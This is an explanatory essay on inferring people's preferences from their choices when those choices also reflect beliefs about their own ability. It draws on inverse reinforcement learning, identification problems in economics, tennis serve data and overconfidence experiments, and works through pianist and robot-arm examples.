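# Separating What People Want from What They Believe They Can Achieve

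## How does belief about one's own ability enter a choice?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to predict how households would respond to a new tax or price, and engineers use it to build machines that learn a task by watching a person do it. Both start from the idea that people tend to choose what they value. But people's choices also depend on what they think they can achieve, and the same choice can have either explanation. An employee who never applies for promotion may not want the job, or may want it but expect to be turned down.

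A person's preference is how much they value an outcome, regardless of how likely they think they are to reach it. Economists measure it as utility, and machine-learning researchers as reward. Actual ability is the person's real chance of success if they try. Believed ability is their estimate of that chance, which can be wrong.

### Two pianists

Suppose a pianist is choosing a piece for a recital. The easy piece is worth 4 to her, and she is certain she can play it. The hard piece is worth u if she succeeds and nothing if she fails, and she puts her chance of success at p. Under the standard theory of rational choice, she should compare the expected utilities of the two pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an act's expected utility as the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the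 act. The expected utility is therefore 4 for the easy piece and p × u for the hard one.

Suppose there are two such pianists. The doubtful pianist longs to play the hard piece (u = 10) but thinks she has only a 30% chance of managing it. The lukewarm pianist is fairly sure she could manage it (p = 0.8) but only mildly wants to play it (u = 3.75). The expected utility of the hard piece is 3 for both.

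People do not pick the better option every single time, so models of choice usually add some noise. The most common way to do this is the softmax choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its expected utility. For the pianists:

P(hard piece) = exp(pu / τ) / [exp(pu / τ) + exp(4 / τ)]

When the temperature τ is near zero, a pianist almost always chooses the better option, and when it is very high, her choice is close to a coin toss. With τ = 1, each pianist plays the hard piece at 27% of her recitals, so someone who only attends the recitals cannot tell the two women apart.

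The difference shows as soon as anything changes. Suppose that lessons raise each pianist's believed chance of success to 0.9, or alternatively that a prize adds 2 to the value of a successful performance:

| | Doubtful pianist (u = 10, p = 0.3) | Lukewarm pianist (u = 3.75, p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | expected utility 3, plays it 27% of the time | expected utility 3, plays it 27% of the time |
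| After lessons | expected utility 9, plays it 99% of the time | expected utility 3.375, plays it 35% of the time |
| With a prize instead | expected utility 3.6, plays it 40% of the time | expected utility 4.6, plays it 65% of the time |

Lessons greatly affect the doubtful pianist's choice but barely affect that of the lukewarm pianist, who would still lean towards the easy piece if success were guaranteed. The prize has more effect on the lukewarm pianist, because its value is weighted by the believed chance of winning it, which is higher for the lukewarm pianist. A teacher who interprets the 27% as dislike will therefore give the doubtful pianist the wrong help.

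This arithmetic requires utilities that do more than rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and staying dry without the umbrella 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. So an observer who wants to predict choices under uncertainty must infer how much more the person values one outcome than another.

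Decision theorists often read the probabilities in a choice as the chooser's own degrees of belief, including beliefs about her own ability. Formally, a pianist's doubt about her playing is no different from a walker's doubt about the weather. In practice, the pianist's doubt is much harder for others to check, because anyone can look up a forecast but only she knows what she expects of herself.

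Interpretations of the noise also differ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the softmax formula through economics and machine learning. In the economists' version, the chooser makes no mistakes, but her choices look random to an observer who cannot see all her reasons, such as a sore wrist that evening. An early machine-learning version treats the same variation as the chooser's error. The formula is compatible with both readings, so a high temperature can mean either that the chooser makes many errors or that the observer is missing much of what influences her choices.

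### From one choice to a course of action

Most activities are sequences of choices, each of which changes what is possible at the next step. The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

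To score an action, the model adds the reward now to the discounted value of what comes later:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here s is the present state, a the action, r the reward, p(s′ | s, a) the chance that the action leads to state s′, and V(s′) the value of being in that state. The softmax rule applies to these Q scores as it did to the two pieces of music. The reward r represents what a person wants, and p represents what they think they can do, because people choose using the probabilities they believe. The doubtful pianist's 0.3 is one of these believed probabilities. Researchers call the full set a person's internal dynamics.

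Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program finds a good policy for a given reward by trial and error. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The person who supplies the behaviour is called the demonstrator.

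The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives one reason for a machine to infer what a demonstrator wants instead of copying the demonstrator's actions. A policy that suits the expert may not suit a learner with a different body or capabilities. A machine that never plays a wrong note should play the hard piece for the doubtful pianist, who values it at 10, and the easy piece for the lukewarm one. Copying would give both the easy piece nearly three times out of four. IRL also works at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, which learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

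However, behaviour alone does not determine the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that many combinations of reward and planning process would produce the same actions, so anyone who infers a reward must first assume something about how the person plans. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual assumption that, apart from some noise in their decisions, people do what is best given their reward and how the task really works. Economists often do the same by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

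For the doubtful pianist, this assumption means that she knows what her actions will lead to, that she could have done any of the things the observer compares her behaviour with, and that she picks among them reliably. Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and each failure leads to a different mistake.

### When beliefs are wrong

Suppose the doubtful pianist would in fact get through the hard piece nine times in ten. An observer who knows this from rehearsals, and assumes she knows it too, has to explain why she plays the piece only 27% of the time. Her choices fit an expected value of 3, and 0.9 × 3.33 = 3, so the observer concludes that she values the piece at 3.33, less than the easy one, when she actually values it at 10. Overconfidence causes the opposite error. If the lukewarm pianist's true chance of success is 0.4, the same reasoning puts her valuation at 7.5 instead of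 3.75, and the observer mistakes her for an enthusiast.

In *Choosing Complexity*, Gill and Qiao (2026) gave 307 students at Purdue University a choice much like the pianists'. The students had to type 20 letters in 60 seconds according to a rule, and could choose either a simpler rule or a more complicated one that paid more for success. In one pair of rules, success paid $5 under the simpler rule and $9 under the more complicated one, while failure paid $1 under either. In pilot sessions where participants could not choose their rule, 98.1% of attempts at the simpler rule succeeded, compared with 51.5% at the more complicated one. At these success rates, the average payoffs are nearly equal, at $4.92 and $5.12, so a student's belief about their own ability could easily determine which rule they chose.

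Students' beliefs about their ability seem to have affected their choices. Before choosing, they took an 11-question reasoning test and guessed their scores. Among students with the same actual score, those who guessed two points too high were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a complicated rule than those who guessed two points too low. An observer who saw only the test scores and the choices might attribute that gap to a desire for money or for a challenge.

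Belief may not account for all of the 21 points. Among students with the same test score, those who rated themselves more highly also tended to succeed more often at the typing tasks, so some of their confidence may have reflected an ability that the reasoning test didn't measure.

Beliefs of this kind also affect choices outside tests and recitals. Banerjee and colleagues simulate a driver on a road with parked cars and patches of ice, where a car on ice slides sideways with probability 0.4. A driver who takes the ice into account steers round it. One with a strong habit of ignoring ice drives straight over it and risks a collision, although she wants to avoid one just as much. An observer who assumes she took the ice into account would conclude that she does not greatly mind hitting parked cars. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) make the general point in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*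 that actions that are poor in the real world may be close to the best available in the world the person imagines. Standard IRL does not distinguish the two worlds, so it learns the wrong reward when they differ.

### When the person can do no better

A person can also judge their abilities correctly, make no mistakes, and still mislead an observer who is wrong about what was possible. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a user who steers an assistive robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints and the joystick is awkward, so at best the user can avoid spilling more than three quarters of the coffee.

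The problem lies in the choice set, the range of behaviours that the person could have produced. For example, suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the user wants the coffee kept in the cup or that the user wants it spilled, and each quarter of a cup kept or spilled counts for one point of reward. The user spills three quarters. If the robot's model includes every result from a full cup to an empty one, in steps of a quarter, the softmax rule with temperature 1 gives an 88% probability that the user wants the coffee spilled, because the user appears to have passed up several options that spilled less. If the model includes only what the user could really have done, which is to spill three quarters or the whole cup, the same rule applied to the same demonstration gives a probability of 27%.

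Better information about the user's beliefs would not help here, because those beliefs are accurate. The robot lacks correct information about the user's limits.

### When execution is unreliable

A beginner at chess wants to win but leaves the queen where the opponent can take it. A safe move was available, and the beginner may see it a moment later. The beginner lacks skill, which Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, call expertise and define as the capability of choosing the actions that best fit one's own objective. Skill in this sense depends on what the person wants, so a player who deliberately loses to a child, and does it smoothly, counts as skilled. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues measure skill by the temperature in the softmax rule, which is low for an expert and high for a novice.

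An observer who mistakes the chess beginner for an expert will think the player sacrificed the queen deliberately or does not care about losing it. Over many choices, an observer who makes this kind of mistake typically underestimates how strongly a person feels. If the doubtful pianist has a temperature of 5 instead of 1, she plays the hard piece 45% of the time, although its expected utility is still 3. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 will estimate that expected utility at 3.8 and think she is almost indifferent between the two pieces.

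This kind of noise makes the gap between two options look smaller but does not reverse their order, because at any temperature the softmax rule still gives a higher probability to the option with the higher expected utility. Mistakes about beliefs or limits can reverse the order, as they did for both pianists and the coffee.

Real novices tend to repeat the same mistakes, unlike the choosers the softmax rule describes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual statistical methods tend to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, whether or not it serves them well, so a habitual mistake can be misread as a preference. They also point out that the people who supply such data, including robot operators and the raters whose judgements train language models, differ widely in proficiency.

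## Why can't choices alone separate wants from beliefs?

Even after ten thousand recitals, an observer could not tell whether the doubtful pianist lacks the desire or the confidence to play the hard piece. Economists call this an identification problem. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a person moves among three states and has two possible actions in each. A perfect record of her behaviour can be summarized by three numbers, the probability of the first action in each state, since the probability of the second is one minus the probability of the first.

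The standard model uses many more numbers than that to explain her choices. It has six rewards, one for each action in each state. It also has twelve beliefs, two for each action in each state, because there are three possible next states and their probabilities must sum to one. The discount factor brings the total to 19 unknowns, against three observed numbers. (Rawat and Rust's formula gives 22, because it includes all 18 transition probabilities and only three rewards.) The gap is wider in larger problems. With ten states and two actions, the model has 201 unknowns and only 10 numbers observed from behaviour.

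Even this count assumes that the observer knows how noisy the choices are. If so, and if the temperature is 1, the softmax rule can be run backwards:

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q is the action's score, as before. The left-hand side is the log-odds of one action against another, which gives only the difference between their scores. For the doubtful pianist, the log of 0.27/0.73 is about −1, so the hard piece scores about one unit less than the easy one. The easy and hard pieces could score 4 and 3, or 104 and 103. The observers in the earlier examples could calculate the hard piece's score only because they already knew what the easy one was worth to her.

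### Different rewards, same behaviour

Now suppose the observer somehow learns all of the person's beliefs and her discount factor. Thirteen unknowns disappear, but six rewards remain against three observed numbers. The shortfall is one number per state, and it has a precise form. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

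Under the new reward, the person behaves exactly as before. Every action in a state loses the same amount, h(s), so the subtraction cannot favour one action over another. Subtracting the next state's h when she gets there cancels the expected bonus for reaching it. Rawat and Rust credit this result, known as reward shaping, to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

We can split the doubtful pianist's recital into two steps. She first picks a piece and then, if she picked the hard one, either succeeds or fails. Choosing the hard piece is worth nothing in itself, success is worth 10, and she puts its probability at 0.3. If we set h to 10 for success and 0 everywhere else, and ignore discounting over a single evening, the reward for success falls to 0 and the reward for choosing the hard piece rises to 0.3 × 10 = 3. These new rewards describe a different woman, who enjoys attempting difficult music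 and doesn't care whether she succeeds. Both women play the hard piece 27% of the time. But if lessons raise their believed chance of success to 0.9, the first will play it 99% of the time, while the second will still play it 27% of the time.

Rawat and Rust give a more extreme example, in which the observer takes the reward for each action to be the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. The doubtful pianist would then get −1.31 from the hard piece and −0.31 from the easy one, and the observer would assume she doesn't care what happens afterwards. This explanation fits any behaviour perfectly, but it amounts to the claim that she does what she does because she likes doing it.

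The same confusion affects machines. In a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by imitation, using a method that mixed up the reward with the workings of the robot's original body. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, it failed completely. A method designed to separate the reward from the dynamics let the robot develop a new crawling gait. But that method is guaranteed to recover the true reward only if the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone, not on the action. In the pianist example, this restriction on the reward would rule out, without checking, the possibility that she enjoys the attempt itself.

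Some predictions are the same whichever explanation of the choices is correct. If the concert hall offers a fee worth 2 for attempting the hard piece, however well it goes, the piece's score rises from 3 to 5 for the doubtful pianist, the lukewarm one and the woman who enjoys the attempt. All three will now play it 73% of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showing that important classes of prediction are robust in this way. Predicting the effect of an appearance fee therefore doesn't require separating wants from beliefs, but deciding whether to offer lessons does.

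### Many beliefs, many preferences

The economist Charles Manski has argued this for decades. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment. One player, the proposer, offers to share a sum of money with a second player, who can accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

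Manski considers six kinds of proposer. Some want only to maximise their own payoff, while others care equally about both players' payoffs (formally, their utility is the two payoffs multiplied together). Each kind may hold any of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. If the sum is $12, their best offers are:

| | Believes acceptance rises from 50% for nothing to certainty at $6 | Believes it rises from 0% to certainty at $6 | Believes it rises from 0% to certainty only at $12 |
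|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about own payoff | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Cares equally about both payoffs | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six offer an even split. For example, a selfish proposer with the third belief thinks an offer of c dollars has a c/12 chance of acceptance, so the expected payoff is (12 − c) × c/12, which is highest at $6. An observer who sees only the $6 offer can't determine the proposer's preference or belief, but an observer who also knows one of them can sometimes work out the other.

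An earlier paper, *Adolescent Econometricians* (Manski, 1993), is about what young people expect to earn if they stay in education, a belief much closer to self-assessed competence. In the model, a young person enrols if the expected gain in income plus their taste for schooling is above zero. Education raises income more for people of higher ability. Economists who study enrolment have often assumed that young people know this and take their own ability into account.

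Suppose instead that young people cannot see how income varies with ability, so they all expect to earn the average income of earlier students. If taste for schooling is unrelated to ability, the more able and the less able will enrol at the same rate. An economist who assumes that the more able expect higher returns will then conclude that young people don't care about the income that education brings. In fact they care a great deal, and more of them would enrol if the returns rose for everyone.

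In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Hanushek objected that many of its results seemed to depend on tastes for schooling rather than on expectations. This criticism is fair for the parts of the model in which taste rises with ability, but it does not apply to the mistake just described, which occurs when taste and ability are unrelated.

### Could bets reveal the belief?

We might try to measure the pianist's belief separately by offering her a bet. Suppose she is indifferent between £100 if she gets through the hard piece and a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of £100. She then seems to put her chance of success at 30%.

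This works only if £100 is worth as much to her after a triumph as after a flop. If she would value the money twice as much after a flop, as a consolation, then being indifferent between the bet and the ticket implies that she puts the chance of a triumph at 46%. The bet pays out only after a triumph, when she values the money less, so she must be fairly confident of one to find the bet as attractive as the ticket.

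Decision theorists study an older form of Manski's problem, which they call state-dependent utility. A choice depends on the probability of each state multiplied by the utility of the outcome in that state. If we double the probability of one state relative to another and halve the utilities in that state, the predicted choices stay the same. Leonard Savage's classic theory derives a unique set of subjective probabilities from a person's choices, but they are unique only by the convention that a prize has the same utility in every state. Edi Karni's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1985) develops the theory without that convention. One solution in this literature is to add preferences over hypothetical situations in which the probabilities are given.

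Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which state comes about, as the pianist can by practising. His *Essays on Economic Decisions under Uncertainty* (1987) collects much of this work. People's choices about how hard to try can supply some of the missing information, but they also make bets on ability harder to interpret. A pianist who has bet £100 on succeeding at the hard piece may practise more, which changes the chance the bet was meant to measure.

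### Any behaviour, any goal

So far the observer has known how the person turns rewards and beliefs into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) considered an observer without that knowledge. They describe a person as a reward and a planner that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner includes everything between wanting and doing, such as biases, limited foresight and beliefs about one's own ability.

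When a chess beginner leaves the queen where the opponent can capture it, the natural explanation is that the player wants to win but often overlooks threats. Other combinations of desires and planning would produce exactly the same moves. The player may plan flawlessly and want only to make these moves, or may always do the worst thing for their own goals and want above all to avoid these moves. The player may also ignore their desires and move by rote, in which case they could want anything. All these explanations fit every game the beginner has played or ever will play.

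Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot rule out these seemingly absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A few extra lines turn the shortest program that reproduces the beginner's moves into a reward for making those moves, and a few more add a planner that chooses whatever is rewarded immediately. The absurd explanation is therefore only slightly longer than the program that reproduces the moves.

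No correct explanation can be much shorter than that, because running its planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour. The absurd pairs are therefore at most a fixed number of lines longer than the simplest explanation. The true pair may well be longer, since it also has to record which parts of the behaviour come from the player's wants and which from their failings. The perverse planner is similarly hard to exclude, because reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds only a few lines.

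One reply is that we need not consider every conceivable planner. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, either by assuming that demonstrators are close to optimal or by including some tasks whose rewards were known. Their results were mixed, but either assumption excludes the perverse planner. The theorem still holds, because the added assumption comes from outside the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such assumptions are necessary, and people make them about each other all the time.

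Two players who make identical moves might have very different brain processes, and it seems that a description of those processes could favour one explanation of their moves over another. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only behaviour. But someone would still have to decide which brain process counts as wanting and which as expecting, and that decision is an assumption of the same general kind.

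The theorem's practical importance is easy to overstate, since hardly anyone would explain a real chess player's moves with a perverse planner. It matters more when the competing explanations are all plausible, such as low confidence and lack of interest, because common sense is then not enough to choose between them.

### Assuming that beliefs are correct

The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations. The observer measures how often each action leads to each result and takes these frequencies as the person's beliefs. In the three-state example, this removes twelve unknowns.

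Some IRL methods make this assumption without stating it. Model-free methods learn directly from records of a state, an action and the state that followed, without estimating transition probabilities, which is convenient when those probabilities are hard to model. But the records contain what really followed each action, so, as Rawat and Rust point out, these methods implicitly assume that the person expected it.

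Manski finds the assumption generally implausible, because people trying to predict the results of their choices face the same difficulties as researchers. Economists have far more data than any teenager, yet they have argued for decades about how much education raises income. Experience does not always correct mistakes either. Suppose, in the schooling model, that abler people also enjoy school more. Those who enrol are then abler than average, so their incomes overstate what a typical young person would earn with the same schooling. Each new generation expects to earn the average income of earlier students, and those who enrol do earn that much on average, so the income figures do not reveal the error.

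If researchers wrongly assume that people's beliefs are correct, more data does not correct the inferred wants. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, simulated people with incorrect beliefs and then estimated their preferences as if the beliefs were correct. The estimates of the three utilities were off by 27%, 40% and 22%, and the errors did not shrink as the sample grew from 300 people to 2,500.

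### Fixing the value of one action

Even with rational expectations and a known discount factor, there are six unknown rewards and only three numbers to infer them from. Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state. That leaves three unknown rewards, which can be calculated exactly. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues modeled readers of serial fiction and set the reward for stopping reading at zero.

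Behaviour can't show whether the fixed point was chosen correctly. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model will fit the observed choices just as well, but its other rewards will also be wrong, and its predictions may be too. For example, giving up a story may relieve one reader and disappoint another. If the model sets the reward for giving up to zero for both, that difference will distort its estimates of how much they enjoy reading.

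### Changing what success is worth

An observer can also infer beliefs without assuming that they are correct, if something changes the value of an outcome by a known amount. The prize offered to the two pianists adds 2 to the value of success, and it raises the doubtful pianist's rate of playing the hard piece from 27% to 40%. In log-odds, the piece's score rises by 0.6. Dividing this by 2 gives her believed chance of success, 0.3. For the lukewarm pianist, the score rises by 1.6, which gives 0.8. This method works only if the observer knows what the prize is worth to each pianist.

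An and colleagues develop a related idea for sequences of choices. When the sequence has no end, they use an additional variable that affects how much the future is worth. This variable must enter the person's utility linearly and change independently of the main state, and the person must correctly understand how it changes. Her beliefs about the main state stay the same as this variable changes the stakes, so her choices at different stakes show how likely she thinks each future is.

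When the sequence of choices does end, the choices made as the end approaches can also separate wants from beliefs. In the last year of a career, a person has no later career to form beliefs about, so her decision to work reflects only what work is worth to her that year. In earlier years, it also reflects what she expects to follow. If her tastes and beliefs stay constant, how her choices change as the end approaches is enough to recover both. With three states, the method needs six consecutive years of data, or four if they include the last year.

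An and colleagues applied this to American women aged 39 to 60, using annual survey data on whether they worked and whether their household income was low, medium or high. They estimated that medium-income households in which the wife worked believed they had only a 55.6% chance of still having a medium income the next year, when the actual chance was 92.1%. According to their simulations, correct beliefs would make low- and medium-income women slightly more likely to work, and high-income women about 6% less likely.

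These estimates also depend on the assumptions that beliefs never change with experience, that the discount factor is known (here 0.95), and that people's beliefs are already known for at least one combination of state and action. To meet the last condition, the researchers assumed that high-income households with a working wife predicted their future income correctly. They also ignored the husband's work decisions and the number of hours the wife worked. If these affected the choices, their influence could appear in the estimates as mistaken beliefs, so misjudgement may not explain the whole gap between 55.6% and 92.1%.

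### Watching the same person in different circumstances

We can use lessons to distinguish the doubtful pianist from the woman who merely enjoys the attempt, because lessons change the chance of success but not the value of success. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version of this, according to Rawat and Rust. An observer who sees the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can identify that person's rewards up to a constant.

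For the pianist, let a be the value she places on the attempt and u the additional value of success. Before the lessons, her behaviour gives a + 0.3u = 3. If she believes after the lessons that her chance is 0.9, and the score rises to 9, then a + 0.9u = 9. The only solution is u = 10 and a = 0, so she values success but places no value on the attempt itself.

But these are the chances she believes she has, and they may differ from the real ones. Suppose the lessons raise her chance to 0.9, but she is slow to trust her progress and puts it at only 0.5. The score of the hard piece rises to 5, and she now plays it 73% of the time. An observer who uses the true chance will write a + 0.9u = 5 and conclude that she values success at 3.33 and the attempt at 2. Even after watching her in two environments, the observer mistakes a lack of confidence for a lack of ambition. Using several environments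 therefore removes the need to fix the value of an action, but the observer still has to know what the person believes in each of them.

The environments must also differ a lot. If the lessons had raised her believed chance only from 0.3 to 0.35, the score would have risen by 0.5, and a small error in measuring how often she plays the piece would have caused a large error in u.

### When the goal is known: tennis

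If we can't infer wants without knowing beliefs, we can start with the wants instead, by studying an activity whose goal is hardly in dispute. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, which studied some of the best players in the world, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. One player serves throughout a tennis game, and the first player to win at least four points with a lead of two wins the game. The researchers assumed that the server wants to win that game, and set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

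Before each serve, the player chooses whether to aim to the receiver's left, to the right or straight at the body. The best choice depends on how likely each serve is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does. These chances may vary with the score and with the direction of recent serves, since repeating a serve can make it more accurate but also easier to return. The researchers estimated the real chances for particular pairs of players from records of professional matches compiled by volunteers. They had 2,937 serves from 346 games of Nadal serving to Djokovic on hard courts.

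Game theory predicts that all three serve directions should win equally often. If serves to the left won more, the server would use them more, and the receiver would pay more attention to that side until the advantage disappeared. Anderson and colleagues found that most of the elite players did not win equally often with each direction. They then calculated the best direction for every situation in a game. Serving in those directions would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, if Djokovic did not adapt. The scoring system magnifies small improvements, so a server who goes from winning 50% of points to 55% goes from winning 50% of games to 62.3%.

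The researchers then inferred the players' beliefs by working out what chances a server would have to believe in for his choices of direction to make sense, allowing for some softmax-style noise. They did this under three assumptions about how far ahead he looks: to the current serve only, to the end of the point (including a possible second serve), or to the end of the game. The end-of-point assumption fitted best in most cases. Given the beliefs it implied, the players' choices were close to the best available, and looking further ahead would have gained them almost nothing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players choose well given what they believe, but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses.

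Choices alone could not make that distinction in the earlier examples, and the tennis researchers needed more than a known goal to make it. In the three-state example, even if the reward and discount factor were known, there would still be twelve unknown beliefs and only three observed numbers to infer them from. The tennis model has 1,788 probabilities that a server could have beliefs about, but only 596 free numbers to observe, two in each of 298 situations. The researchers had to assume that these probabilities follow a simple pattern, and described the real ones with only 32 parameters. The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead servers are assumed to plan. The version of the model in which servers plan for the whole game implied that they were too pessimistic about their chances, and the researchers nearly always rejected that version.

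Other researchers doubt that there is any mistake to explain. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves from 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates fit the theory very closely and women's somewhat less closely, with a better fit for higher-ranked players than for others. Anderson and colleagues reply that earlier tests treated each point as a separate contest, which hides small differences that build up over a game. To check that imprecise estimates did not produce their result, they also repeated the analysis with many other probabilities consistent with the data. This is a good reason to think that some gains are available, though the 91.5% figure depends on one of the best returners in the game failing to notice a change of plan.

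The inferred beliefs concern the receiver as well as the server, so they do not purely measure a player's confidence in their own serve. Even in tennis, the goal is only approximately known. A player may save a favourite serve for a more important game, or avoid one that hurts a sore shoulder. The model includes neither motive, so both would appear as mistaken beliefs about which serves win.

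## How well do people judge their own ability, and how far does it drive what they choose?

Anderson and colleagues had to infer what tennis players believed about their serves from the serves themselves. In a laboratory, researchers can instead ask people how good they think they are and pay them for accurate answers. The simplest method is to offer people a small prize for correctly guessing their own score or rank. But a single guess doesn't show how sure someone is. A student who guesses that she came first out of four may be certain of it, or may think it has only a 40% chance of being true and that each other place is less likely.

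A fuller method is to ask for the probability of every possible score. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, paid participants for these probabilities using the quadratic scoring rule:

payment in dollars = 1 + 2p − (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities)

Here p is the probability that the participant gave to the score she actually got. A participant who reports complete certainty earns $2 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. If a student thinks she has a 70% chance of having scored 8 and a 30% chance of having scored 7, her expected payment is $1.58 if she reports those probabilities and $1.40 if she claims to be certain of the 8. Honest reporting is the best strategy only for people who want to maximize their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk has a reason to spread her stated probabilities more widely than her real ones.

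### Score, rank and certainty

Researchers use the word "overconfidence" for several errors. Moore and Healy call it overestimation when people think they performed better than they did, as when a student who answered three questions correctly believes she answered five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is right, whether the estimate is high or low.

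To compare these errors on the same tasks, Moore and Healy had 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Six quizzes were easy, six were of medium difficulty and six were hard. Before and after each quiz, the students gave probabilities for their own score and for that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The averages after taking the quiz were:

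| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Score participants thought they had | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

Overplacement here is participants' estimated lead over the other person minus their actual lead. On hard quizzes, participants overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others.

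Moore and Healy attribute this hard-easy pattern to people not knowing exactly how well they or others did. Before seeing a quiz, the students expected to score 5.36 on average and expected the same of the other person. After a hard quiz, they could tell they had done badly but not exactly how badly, so they overestimated their scores. Their average estimate of their own score moved 83% of the way from 5.36 to the true average. They knew even less about the other person's score, and their estimate of it moved only a little over half of the way. People who reason sensibly from incomplete information would make errors of this kind, and 18 rounds of feedback did not reduce them.

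This theory doesn't explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. The students were about 90% confident in score ranges that contained the true score only 73% of the time.

An observer therefore can't correct for overconfidence by assuming that everyone is less able than they believe, because the direction of the error depends on how hard the task is and on whether success means reaching a fixed standard or beating other people. A pianist with a very hard piece may overestimate her chance of getting through it, while also believing that her rivals would play it better. She might then attempt it at a recital but refuse to enter a competition with it, even if she cares equally about succeeding at both. The observer also can't measure her confidence at one activity and apply the result to another. Li (2024) tested people on forecasting baseball, solving pattern puzzles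 and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks.

### Can most people be better than average?

In a survey by Ola Svenson, 77% of Swedish participants rated themselves as safer drivers than the median. Only half of a group can be above its median, so many psychologists and economists took results like this as proof of overconfidence. Benoît and Dubra (2007) showed in *Overconfidence?* that such results can occur without any error of reasoning.

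In their example, a population contains equal numbers of good, middling and poor drivers, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 0, 40% and 80%. At first, nobody knows which type they are. After one period, 60% of the drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them should conclude that they are good with probability 5/9, middling with probability 1/3 and poor with probability 1/9. That implies an accident risk of 22%, compared with a population average of 40%, so 60% of drivers rightly judge themselves better than average. The 40% who had an accident should conclude that they are poor with probability 2/3 and middling with probability 1/3. Averaged over the whole population, these beliefs assign one third to each type, which matches the true proportions.

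Benoît and Dubra (2011) published the argument in *Apparent Overconfidence*, concluding that better-than-average data alone can't demonstrate overconfidence. A convincing test has to show that people's beliefs could not have come from rational learning. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, devised tests of this kind and found real overplacement in two experiments with easy quizzes. A study of 1,016 people's judgements of their performance on two cognitive tests, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Signals*, also rejected the rational model. Some overplacement is therefore real, but the percentage of people who call themselves above average doesn't measure it.

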